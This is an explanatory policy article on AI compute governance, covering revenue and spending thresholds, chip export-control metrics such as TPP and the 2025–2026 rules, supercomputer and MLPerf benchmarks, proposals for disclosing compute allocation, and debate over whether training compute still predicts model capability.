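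This delay can be long for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company expected $10.9 billion in the second, according to R&D World. Suppose a new developer grew at the same rate from $20 million in its first quarter of sales, starting in January. Its revenue would be about $400 million that year and about $530 million in the first quarter of the next. California would still not treat it as large until the following January, nine months after that quarter ended. The FRONTIER Act reduces this delay by checking the previous 36 months at the start of every month.

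Research spending is a better early signal than the number of users because developers have to pay for chips and staff before they have a model to sell. A draft statute by Ball uses an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States over twelve months, but users arrive only after release.

Even a spending test fails if dangerous capabilities become cheap. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and that they have no very good way to regulate the developers of such models. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure and keeping special rules for the largest developers, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear among those developers first.

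## The case for measuring chips and delivered computing

A company must obtain and install chips before it can train a model, so a government that tracks chips can act before the model exists. Ansari lists three properties that make computing hardware attractive to regulators: large clusters draw enough power to be detected, governments can exclude buyers by refusing export licences, and performance can be measured. Data and algorithms are harder to control because people can copy them. The supply chain is also narrow. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.

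Export officials need a formula for chip performance, not just a count of chips, because one new chip can do as much arithmetic as dozens of old ones. The United States has introduced three such formulas since 1991, usually because the previous one measured new products poorly.

### From supercomputers to AI chips

In 1991 the United States and its allies adopted composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula multiplied a processor's speed by a factor for the length of the numbers it handled, 1/3 + bits/96, so operations on 64-bit numbers counted in full and those on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds. In a machine with several processors, the formula discounted every processor after the first. In many designs, the discount depended on how fast the processors could exchange data.

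Ordinary commercial machines kept reaching the limits. In 1991 the US government defined a supercomputer as anything above 195 million theoretical operations per second. By 2002 it had set the main licensing threshold for countries such as China and Russia at 190 billion.

Adjusted peak performance (APP) replaced CTP in 2006. It counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which suit weather forecasting and weapons simulation. It multiplies the speed of vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, by 0.9, and the speed of other processors by 0.3. These weights roughly account for vector processors coming closer to their peak speed on scientific work. AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a very fast chip built only for AI could have an APP of almost zero.

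The export rules of October 2022 dealt with this by counting short numbers in proportion to their length. Officials later named the measure total processing performance:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length

Nvidia's H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, has a TPP of 148 × 16, or just under 2,400. The H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each operation then counts half as much, so its TPP stays the same. The rules exclude the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for matrices in which half the entries are zero.

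### Chips designed to the limits

The 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and had links that could move at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip in use, scored about 5,000 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. It modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Nvidia could legally sell both the A800 and the H800 in China without a licence.

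| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 900 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | about 900 |

The limit on links was reasonable in principle, because slow links leave chips waiting for one another during training. But engineers can hide some of this delay by having the chips calculate while the data is moving, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on H800s.

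In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, replaced the test for links with one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. A TPP score of 4,800 became enough by itself to put a chip in the most restricted class, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) also states. A chip that scores at least 1,600 is in the same class if its density is at least 5.92. A second, less restricted class covers chips that score between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that score above 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

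Without a density limit, a manufacturer could split a powerful chip into several weak ones. If it cut an H100, which has an area of 814 square millimetres, into seven equal chips, each would score only about 2,260, but its density would still be 19.4, more than three times the limit. A chip can pass only if it uses a lot of silicon for little performance, which makes it an expensive way to buy computing.

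The H20 passes narrowly, with a score 32 points below 2,400 and a density, on a full-sized chip like the H100's, of 2.9, compared with a limit of 3.2. Nvidia also made a slower version of a graphics card for China. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, and the Chinese version, the 4090 D, scores about 4,700. This is the same bunching that economists found in houses with nine windows, although Nvidia's customers did lose some performance. BIS had expected something like this. Mondaq describes a "gray zone" of chips that stay below the density limit but defeat the purpose of the rule. Exporters had to notify the government before selling them and could face new restrictions later.

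### Why the H20's memory mattered

TPP measures arithmetic, but a chip running a language model for users often spends more time reading from memory. It has to read every active weight to generate each token. A model with 30 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers occupies 60 gigabytes, which an H20 can read 67 times a second and an H100 56 times. Those rates set the maximum number of tokens per second for a single user, so the H20 is about 19 percent faster at this job, even though its TPP is only 15 percent of the H100's.

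The H20's advantage disappears when many people use the model at once. Each time a chip reads the weights, it can produce one token for every user in a batch, until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. At peak speeds, an H20 reaches this point at about 37 users and an H100 at about 295. With very large batches, the H100 can produce almost seven times as many tokens as the H20. These figures leave out the memory traffic from rereading each user's conversation, and including it would favour the H20.

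In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 and for chips that matched its memory or link bandwidth. It allowed sales again that summer. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to the legal-news site JD Supra.

### The January 2026 limits

The resulting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sets limits for arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth. An exporter can ask for case-by-case review of a sale to China or Macau if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Otherwise officials presume that they will refuse the licence. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X's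 TPP is less than one percent below the limit, so officials appear to have set the limit around existing products. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

The rule makes it harder to qualify a chip by designing it to fall just under the limit. It covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it, so a new chip designed to score 20,999 would not qualify. The applicant must also explain any change in a chip's specifications since launch.

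The export rule limits quantity as well as performance. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. For example, if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to those American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The applicant must also show that the exports would not delay American orders.

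Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States with no financial interest in the sale must test a sample from each shipment and confirm its total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. This is much stronger outside verification than any of the training-compute laws require. However, a test can more easily show that a chip reaches a certain speed than that it can never exceed it, particularly if the manufacturer slowed the chip with software that a customer might remove.

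### Peak speed and useful speed

Peak speed is useful for export control because a seller cannot lower it without changing the chip. A seller could easily lower a measurement of sustained speed by running the chip with poor software, which the buyer could later improve. Someone paying for a computer, however, needs to know how close it will come to its peak speed, and that depends on the job.

Supercomputer operators have measured delivered computing for decades with Linpack, the test behind the TOP500 ranking. The machine solves a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Solving n equations takes about 2/3 × n³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the running time. The matrix has only n² entries, so the machine uses each number many times after loading it, and a processor with fast arithmetic can score well even if its memory is slow.

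A newer test, HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients), solves the kind of equations engineers use to simulate heat or fluids. Nearly all the entries in the equations' matrix are zero, and each row has at most 27 that are not. The processor does only one multiplication and one addition with each entry it reads, so it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

The American supercomputer El Capitan led both the TOP500 and HPCG lists of June 2025. The table compares it with Japan's older Fugaku, in petaflop/s (10^15 FLOP/s).

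| | El Capitan | Fugaku |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 2,746 | 537 |
| Linpack | 1,742 (63% of peak) | 442 (82%) |
| HPCG | 17.4 (0.6%) | 16.0 (3.0%) |

El Capitan is almost four times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but only 9 percent faster on HPCG. A laboratory that mostly ran simulations limited by memory would gain very little from using El Capitan instead of Fugaku.

Operators can tune for both tests. For Linpack, they choose a problem large enough to fill the memory, because larger problems involve more arithmetic for each number moved. They also adjust how the software divides the matrix among processors, and reserve the whole machine for the run. For HPCG, they can reorder the calculations so that more processors work at once, but they may not use a problem so small that it fits in the processors' fast local memory, or write code that exploits the known pattern of the test's matrix. If a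 reordering makes the method need more steps, the extra steps add to the run time but don't count toward the score.

Neither test measures AI training directly. Training consists mostly of multiplying dense matrices, which makes it more like Linpack than HPCG, but it uses lower-precision numbers than either test. On a version of Linpack that allows low-precision arithmetic, El Capitan reached about 16,700 petaflop/s, almost ten times its score on standard 64-bit Linpack. A buyer who ranked AI computers by their 64-bit results could easily choose the wrong one.

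MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures AI training more directly. Each participant trains a specified model on specified data until it reaches a required quality, and the result is the time taken. A supplier therefore gains nothing from arithmetic that is fast but too imprecise to train the model. In June 2023, Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave completed the test based on GPT-3 in 10.9 minutes with 3,584 H100s. That November, Nvidia completed it in 3.9 minutes with 10,752. Three times as many chips would ideally have cut the time to 3.6 minutes, so coordinating the larger cluster added relatively little time.

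Participants can also tune their systems to shorten time to train. In MLPerf's stricter division, they must use the reference model but may adjust settings such as the batch size, and they can write software specifically for the few models in the suite. They also choose which tests to enter, so a missing result may hide a weakness. MLPerf reduces the role of luck by requiring several runs, dropping the fastest and slowest, and averaging the rest. But the large language-model test covers only a small part of a full training run. A buyer can learn little from a run of a few minutes about how often a cluster will break down over three months, and would have to test that separately before paying for sustained performance.

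### Thresholds for whole clusters

Regulators can also set a threshold for the combined computing speed of a group of chips. The Biden order's cluster threshold applied only to machines with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, as Ansari notes. Reaching the threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, but about half as many at their 8-bit peak. The order did not specify which number format to use, an ambiguity that TPP avoids.

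A developer with 50,000 H100s would have been below the order's threshold under either reading, yet at 40 percent utilisation it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The order also counted only machines in a single data centre, so two neighbouring sites could each stay below the threshold.

In January 2025 the Biden administration applied TPP limits to whole countries. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes cumulative caps for a middle tier of countries that included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. The basic cap was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with exceptions for approved operators. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, then formally withdrew it in November 2026.

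The rule that replaced it took effect on 19 November and covers computing that Chinese companies rent without owning a chip. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country on a list of US arms-embargoed destinations. Existing providers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That gives them until mid-February 2027.

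This is a big change in what BIS regulates. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the agency used to advise companies that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, so a company may argue in court that existing law does not grant that authority.

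Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s, less than a hundredth the size of the cluster in the Biden order. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years for 10^26. A threshold this low restricts much more than frontier training. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that it also covers large deployments that run finished models for users.

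The new rule improves on the Biden order by adding up linked data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that these include sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a single whole. But the summaries of the rule suggest that if a company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, none would reach the threshold, even though the company would have 7,000 chips. These could not easily train one large model together, but they could serve users or run thousands of small experiments. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres in the United States, although it expects BIS to clarify this.

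### H100-equivalents

Analysts often convert different chips into H100-equivalents so they can add them up. By TPP, an H200 counts as one H100, an MI325X as 1.3 and an H20 as 0.15. By memory bandwidth, the same three chips count as 1.4, 1.8 and 1.2. The ranking therefore depends on the workload, and a total in H100-equivalents means little unless the analyst gives the conversion rates.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s abroad, about a third of the computing they could use to train the most advanced models. It calls such numbers illustrative, and they depend heavily on the estimation model. In April it estimated that remote access made up more than a third of all China's compute, but its new model puts that share at about a fifth.

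ChinaTalk also compares the rented pool with the 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for data centres in Southeast Asia. BIS returned their applications without action. These chips would have nearly doubled the rented pool as measured by TPP. Their memory bandwidth equals that of about 1.6 million H100s, so they could have more than doubled the pool's capacity for serving users.

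The number of chips in the world is somewhat more certain than their combined value. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Most of the remaining 4.5 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners outside China.

Financial markets are also trying to turn computing into a standard product. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that the exchange operator CME plans futures contracts based on hourly rental prices for H100s and B200s. CME has postponed the October start date and still needs regulatory approval. The US commodities regulator has asked for comments on such contracts, and one unresolved question is whether computing is standardised and interchangeable enough to trade. CME plans to use a separate price index for each chip, so even in this market a B200 would not count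 as a fixed number of H100s.

### Counting GPU-hours by purpose

The new export rule already takes into account the purpose of computing as well as its quantity. It requires no licence for computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees next. ChinaTalk notes that a global technology company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance, accounts for 69 percent of the revenue of DayOne, which operates the two largest sites in Malaysia's Johor region. If BIS interprets the exemption broadly, a large share of the rented chips could be exempt. To apply the exemption properly, officials would have to know what those chips were used for.

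*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI companies keep this kind of record for all their computing, so that they can prove they have slowed the development of more capable AI while continuing to serve customers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that limits on large training runs would not be enough, because researchers could keep discovering better methods through small experiments, then use them all at once when the government approved the next run. Dean and Larsen would count exploratory research, which the EU's training-compute total leaves out.

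Their system starts with a log of every job. Each entry records the number of GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, along with the type of chip and the time. The other details depend on the job:

- For research and development, the log identifies the person responsible, the code and the datasets. It also links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started.
- For customer use, it records the account, the model and the number of tokens, and whether the results feed into training. It keeps the transcript unless the customer has an agreement that forbids this.
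- For the company's own use of its models, it also links to any research jobs that the model launched.
- For safety monitoring, it links to the work under observation.

The company then converts the GPU-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents and publishes the conversion rates. Compliance with a limit could depend on these rates. Suppose a company uses 25,000 H100s for research on new capabilities and 75,000 H200s to serve customers. Research takes 25 percent of the total if the rates are based on TPP, but about 19 percent if they are based on memory bandwidth. A company facing a 20 percent cap on research would therefore prefer rates based on memory bandwidth.

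Next, AI systems and human reviewers classify the jobs. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, generating data and running experiments to improve algorithms. A project that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define, but think its exact position matters little as long as companies cannot make large capability gains through work classified as something else. This will be difficult to ensure, because separating two kinds of AI research requires judgement about what the researchers are trying to achieve. Recognising AI training is a simpler task, and Ansari reports that software can do it with 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperate.

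Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals every two weeks. They illustrate the format with an invented company before and after it shifts computing away from capabilities research.

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
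| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training counts towards capabilities, whose share of the total falls from 66 percent before the change to 20 percent after it. In the newsletter version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and have little confidence in any particular detail of the plan.

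The company would also publish descriptions of, for example, 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their computing use. If the company had misclassified a tenth of that computing, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96 percent of the time. If it had misclassified only 2 percent, the chance would fall to 45 percent. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work from its description.

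An independent auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic procedure could not reliably verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have too much to gain by cheating. They believe additional audit measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even under serious pressure. That figure is an estimate for a system that companies have yet to build. It assumes that the auditor can confirm that the visible chips did the work the company claims and can find any chips the company has hidden, both of which Lifland considers necessary for any such system. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about computing outside the company and about capabilities work filed under another heading, since both can happen without anyone deliberately lying.

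The effect of a 6 percent error on a 15 percent cap depends on what the 6 percent is measured against. If it is measured against all the company's computing, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research could be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. If it is measured against the capabilities figure, the true share would be at most about 16 percent. The first error would seriously weaken the cap, though an auditor could still easily distinguish that company from one using 66 percent.

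Even accurate accounts of computing use would not show when a cap should apply. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also favour moving resources away from the riskiest research, but only after automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk. Their version would therefore need a capability test to trigger the cap and a record of computing use to enforce it.

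## Does training compute still track capability?

Supporters and critics of compute thresholds agree that training compute is a rough guide to capability, but disagree about how rough it has become since governments set thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Better methods have weakened the link between compute and prediction error, and reinforcement learning has weakened the link between prediction error and capability.

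### The evidence for a link

On the scaling curve that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, the prediction error eventually approaches zero as compute grows. Real text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, because a writer could often have chosen a different word. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a revised law with a floor, based on the experiments behind their model Chinchilla. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* rewrites it in terms of compute:

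L = 1.69 + 514.5 / C^0.156 + 560.2 / C^0.1512

L is the error, C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.69 is the floor. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text. The formula gives an error of 1.85 at 10^25 FLOP and 1.80 at 10^26, so the tenfold increase in compute reduces the part of the error above the floor by 30 percent. The constants apply only to the text and training methods in those experiments.

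Test scores follow compute less closely. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI studied eleven families of models whose compute spanned five orders of magnitude. He used the smaller models to predict the scores of models with ten times the compute on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. His predictions were off by 6 percentage points for the average score and 18 for single tasks. Compute was therefore a better guide to general ability than to any particular skill, which is a problem for laws that mainly target particular skills such as hacking.

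Newer evidence comes from Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models, which is their prediction error after the first large training run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, lists the loss and a capability score for ten models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to an unreleased one from November. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across the ten models, the correlation between loss and score is about −0.98, where −1 would mean that the score rises in a perfect straight line as loss falls.

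This correlation is weaker evidence of a link between loss and scores than it looks, because loss fell and scores rose over the same two and a half years. Almost any two measures of progress over that period would correlate strongly. Three of the ten models had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the same correlation for training compute, because the company has not published its totals. Epoch AI has both compute estimates and index scores for many models, but a correlation between them is least reliable at the frontier. Estimators sometimes infer a closed model's compute from its test scores, and including such models would strengthen the correlation whether or not compute and capability were actually linked.

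### Hooker's critique

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, made the fullest case that the link between training compute and capability was already too unstable to support a legal threshold. Her most direct evidence is that small models had begun to beat large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

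These comparisons exaggerate the point, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, so Falcon took roughly five times as much compute, although it has about 20 times as many parameters.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B and came out five months later. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched Llama on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge (88.5 percent against 88.6), and scored much higher on competition mathematics (90.2 percent against 73.8). The EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations lies between the two, so the law presumes systemic risk only for Llama, although DeepSeek-V3 did about as well or better on these tests.

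Hooker gives several reasons why such reversals happen. Removing duplicate and low-quality text lets a developer reach the same performance with fewer tokens. Fine-tuning a model on instructions, teaching it to use tools and connecting it to a search system greatly improve its ability with few additional operations. A new architecture can completely change the relationship between compute and capability, as the transformer did for language. Hooker expects another such change because current networks are inefficient. They learn common patterns early, then use most of their extra size to learn rare ones.

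She also objects that training compute leaves out operations at inference. A model can reason at length before it answers, or produce many answers and keep the best. Hooker cites a 2023 study by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which techniques of this kind improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would have. With a 20-fold gain, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that didn't use these techniques.

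Hooker doubts that anyone could use the relationship between compute and capability to choose a threshold, even if it were stable. Scaling laws reliably predict pretraining loss, but a regulator needs to know when a dangerous ability will appear, and abilities often improve irregularly. Researchers usually fit their curves to fewer than 100 models, then have to extend them well beyond the data. She accepts that some abilities improve more regularly than others. Code generation, for example, has followed a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude. But she found no policy that explained why its threshold was 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number.

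A single compute threshold also does not account for differences between kinds of models. A model that serves many languages needs extra compute for each one, so a threshold may penalise it even if it is no more dangerous. Biological models need much less compute, and the Biden order set a lower threshold for them. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded that threshold by a factor of six but did not appear riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

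Finally, training compute doesn't measure safety training, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in how readily they help a criminal. This is Hooker's weakest objection to using compute as a filter, because a regulator can discover the difference by testing both models once they cross the threshold.

### How rough can a filter be?

Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that compute only has to identify models worth examining. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) sides with the critics in rejecting the claim that training compute determines capability at the frontier, but he still calls thresholds a useful first screen.

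How well such a screen works depends on how strongly compute and capability are correlated and how low the threshold is. Suppose that capability and the logarithm of compute both follow bell curves, and that a regulator wants to find the most capable tenth of models. Examining the top tenth by compute would find about 69 percent of these models if the correlation were 0.9, and about 32 percent if it were 0.5.

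The regulator can make up for a weaker correlation between compute and capability by examining more models. If it examined the top 30 percent by compute, it would find about 98 percent of the most capable tenth of models at a correlation of 0.9 and 65 percent at 0.5. Heim and Koessler's reply is therefore sound only for a threshold low enough to include many models that turn out to be harmless, not for one that only a handful of models exceed. Hooker would instead examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked on a combination of measures.

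### How quickly a fixed threshold loses value

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of compute buys. As it rises, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls:

C = C₀ / r^t

C₀ is the compute needed at the start, r is the yearly improvement and t is the number of years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. They differ so much partly because they measure different things.

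The figure of about 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed prediction error halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Prediction error misses most of what developers gain from post-training. Epoch AI later used combined test scores, which do include such gains, and estimated the improvement at a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

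The highest figures, from 16 to 60, measure catch-up, which is the fall over time in the least compute any later model needs to match a score that a frontier model has reached. Catch-up is usually faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the result is possible and can learn from the leader's outputs.

The table applies each rate to a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden signed his order.

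| Yearly improvement | What the estimate holds fixed | Compute needed in October 2026 | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Prediction error | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 25 months |
| 6 times | Combined test score | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 15 months |
| 16 times | A score the frontier has already reached | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 10 months |
| 60 times | A score the frontier has already reached | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 7 months |

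If the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, reaching it would now take slightly more compute than DeepSeek-V3 did. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $145 million, this run would cost about $5 million. At a factor of 6 each year, it would cost less than $700,000. Both runs would use less compute than the EU's systemic-risk threshold and far less than California's. A model trained with slightly less compute than California's threshold could now have capabilities that would have required 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023 at the slower rate, or about 2 × 10^28 at the faster one.

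The uncertainty is much larger than the table suggests. At the lowest catch-up rate in Epoch AI's range, the capability would still need 10^26 FLOP, and at the highest it would need only 8 × 10^20. The highest rate is hard to believe over three years, because a single H100 at 40 percent utilisation could perform 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP, more than half that amount, in two weeks. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* reports a fall of 3.5 powers of ten a year, or about 3,000-fold, for one range of capability, even with an influential model excluded. No one could sensibly project that rate forward. According to the paper's own discussion, the results span a wide interval and depend on choices that should matter little.

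The calculation also makes several assumptions:

- The rate is constant. Efficiency could improve faster as AI takes over more of the research, or slow down once developers have found the easy savings.
- Every capability becomes cheaper at the same rate. Reasoning about mathematics may need less compute each year while knowledge of obscure facts does not, because a small model has less room to store it. A weapon that depended on rare technical knowledge would then stay out of reach of small models for longer.
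- Savings carry over from one scale to another. A method that halves the cost of a 10^26 run may do much less for a run of 10^23.
- Developers have access to the best methods. A secret technique at one company does nothing for a start-up until someone leaks or rediscovers it.
- An equal score means equal capability. If the cheaper model has trained on questions like those in the test, it may do worse on real work.
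- The older model's operations are comparable with the newer one's. A cheap model may need a larger teacher or much more inference, so some of the apparent saving is compute that the total leaves out.

Most of these assumptions make the fall look larger than it is, but an error in the first could make it look either larger or smaller. Even if the requirement fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, half the slowest rate in the table, it would have dropped to 3 × 10^25 by October 2026, and a threshold that was right in 2023 would be more than three times too high.

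### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. After pretraining, a model may already solve a hard problem occasionally. Reinforcement learning makes it find the right steps reliably, and teaches it to reason for longer and check its work.

OpenAI's models are a clear example. The losses in the table measure the models' performance on the company's own code, and 机器之心 reports them alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the index.

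| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models that OpenAI trained heavily with reinforcement learning. They score far above GPT-4o despite almost identical losses. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Kaplan uses these figures to argue against a limit on pretraining loss, since such a limit could stop GPT-4.5 while allowing the stronger o3.

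The figures are weaker evidence against a limit on training compute, because the legal total includes compute used for reinforcement learning. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore have very different totals. If OpenAI used a lot of compute on this stage for o3, a full count would have reflected some of the improvement.

GPT-5 is a better test of whether compute itself tracks capability. Epoch AI concluded in 2025, from estimates of both totals, that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, even with post-training included. Yet Epoch AI's index is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150, while GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's version. OpenAI had apparently gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI expected this drop in training compute to be temporary, because reinforcement learning still used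 little compute in 2025 and would use far more as companies expanded it.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits most of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may distort the comparison between its older and newer models.

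Pretraining then began to improve quickly again. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for slowing AI development. Pachocki admits that this measure misses the large gains from reasoning, but argues that wholly new abilities come mainly from better pretraining. For instance, OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results when the loss reached about 0.76. He attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, so compute has remained important at OpenAI. However, he does not separate the effects of the two.

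Loss is also an unstable substitute for compute. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but the capability index had not accelerated to match. Developers also measure loss on different text and in different units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

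### Inference and distillation

Longer inference makes a trained model more capable without adding to its training compute. The extra inference compute can be tiny by comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens in its median successful attack on AISI's Zero Energy range. OpenAI has not published Astra's size, but a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters would need about 5 × 10^18 FLOP to process that many tokens, not counting the extra compute for long contexts. That is about 1/600,000 of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

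Inference is also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model could use more compute at inference. He gives no measurement to support that hundredfold reduction, and it cannot apply to every task. Repeated attempts help most when the model can check which one succeeded, as with a computer program that either runs or crashes, and less with a laboratory procedure whose result takes weeks. Inference also costs money each time, so a criminal may get one good result cheaply but be unable to afford millions.

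Distillation transfers capability from a large "teacher" model to a small one, so the small model skips much of the trial and error the teacher needed. The EU's compute count leaves out the teacher's training, so the small model can look very efficient even though it could not exist without a teacher that took a lot of compute to train.

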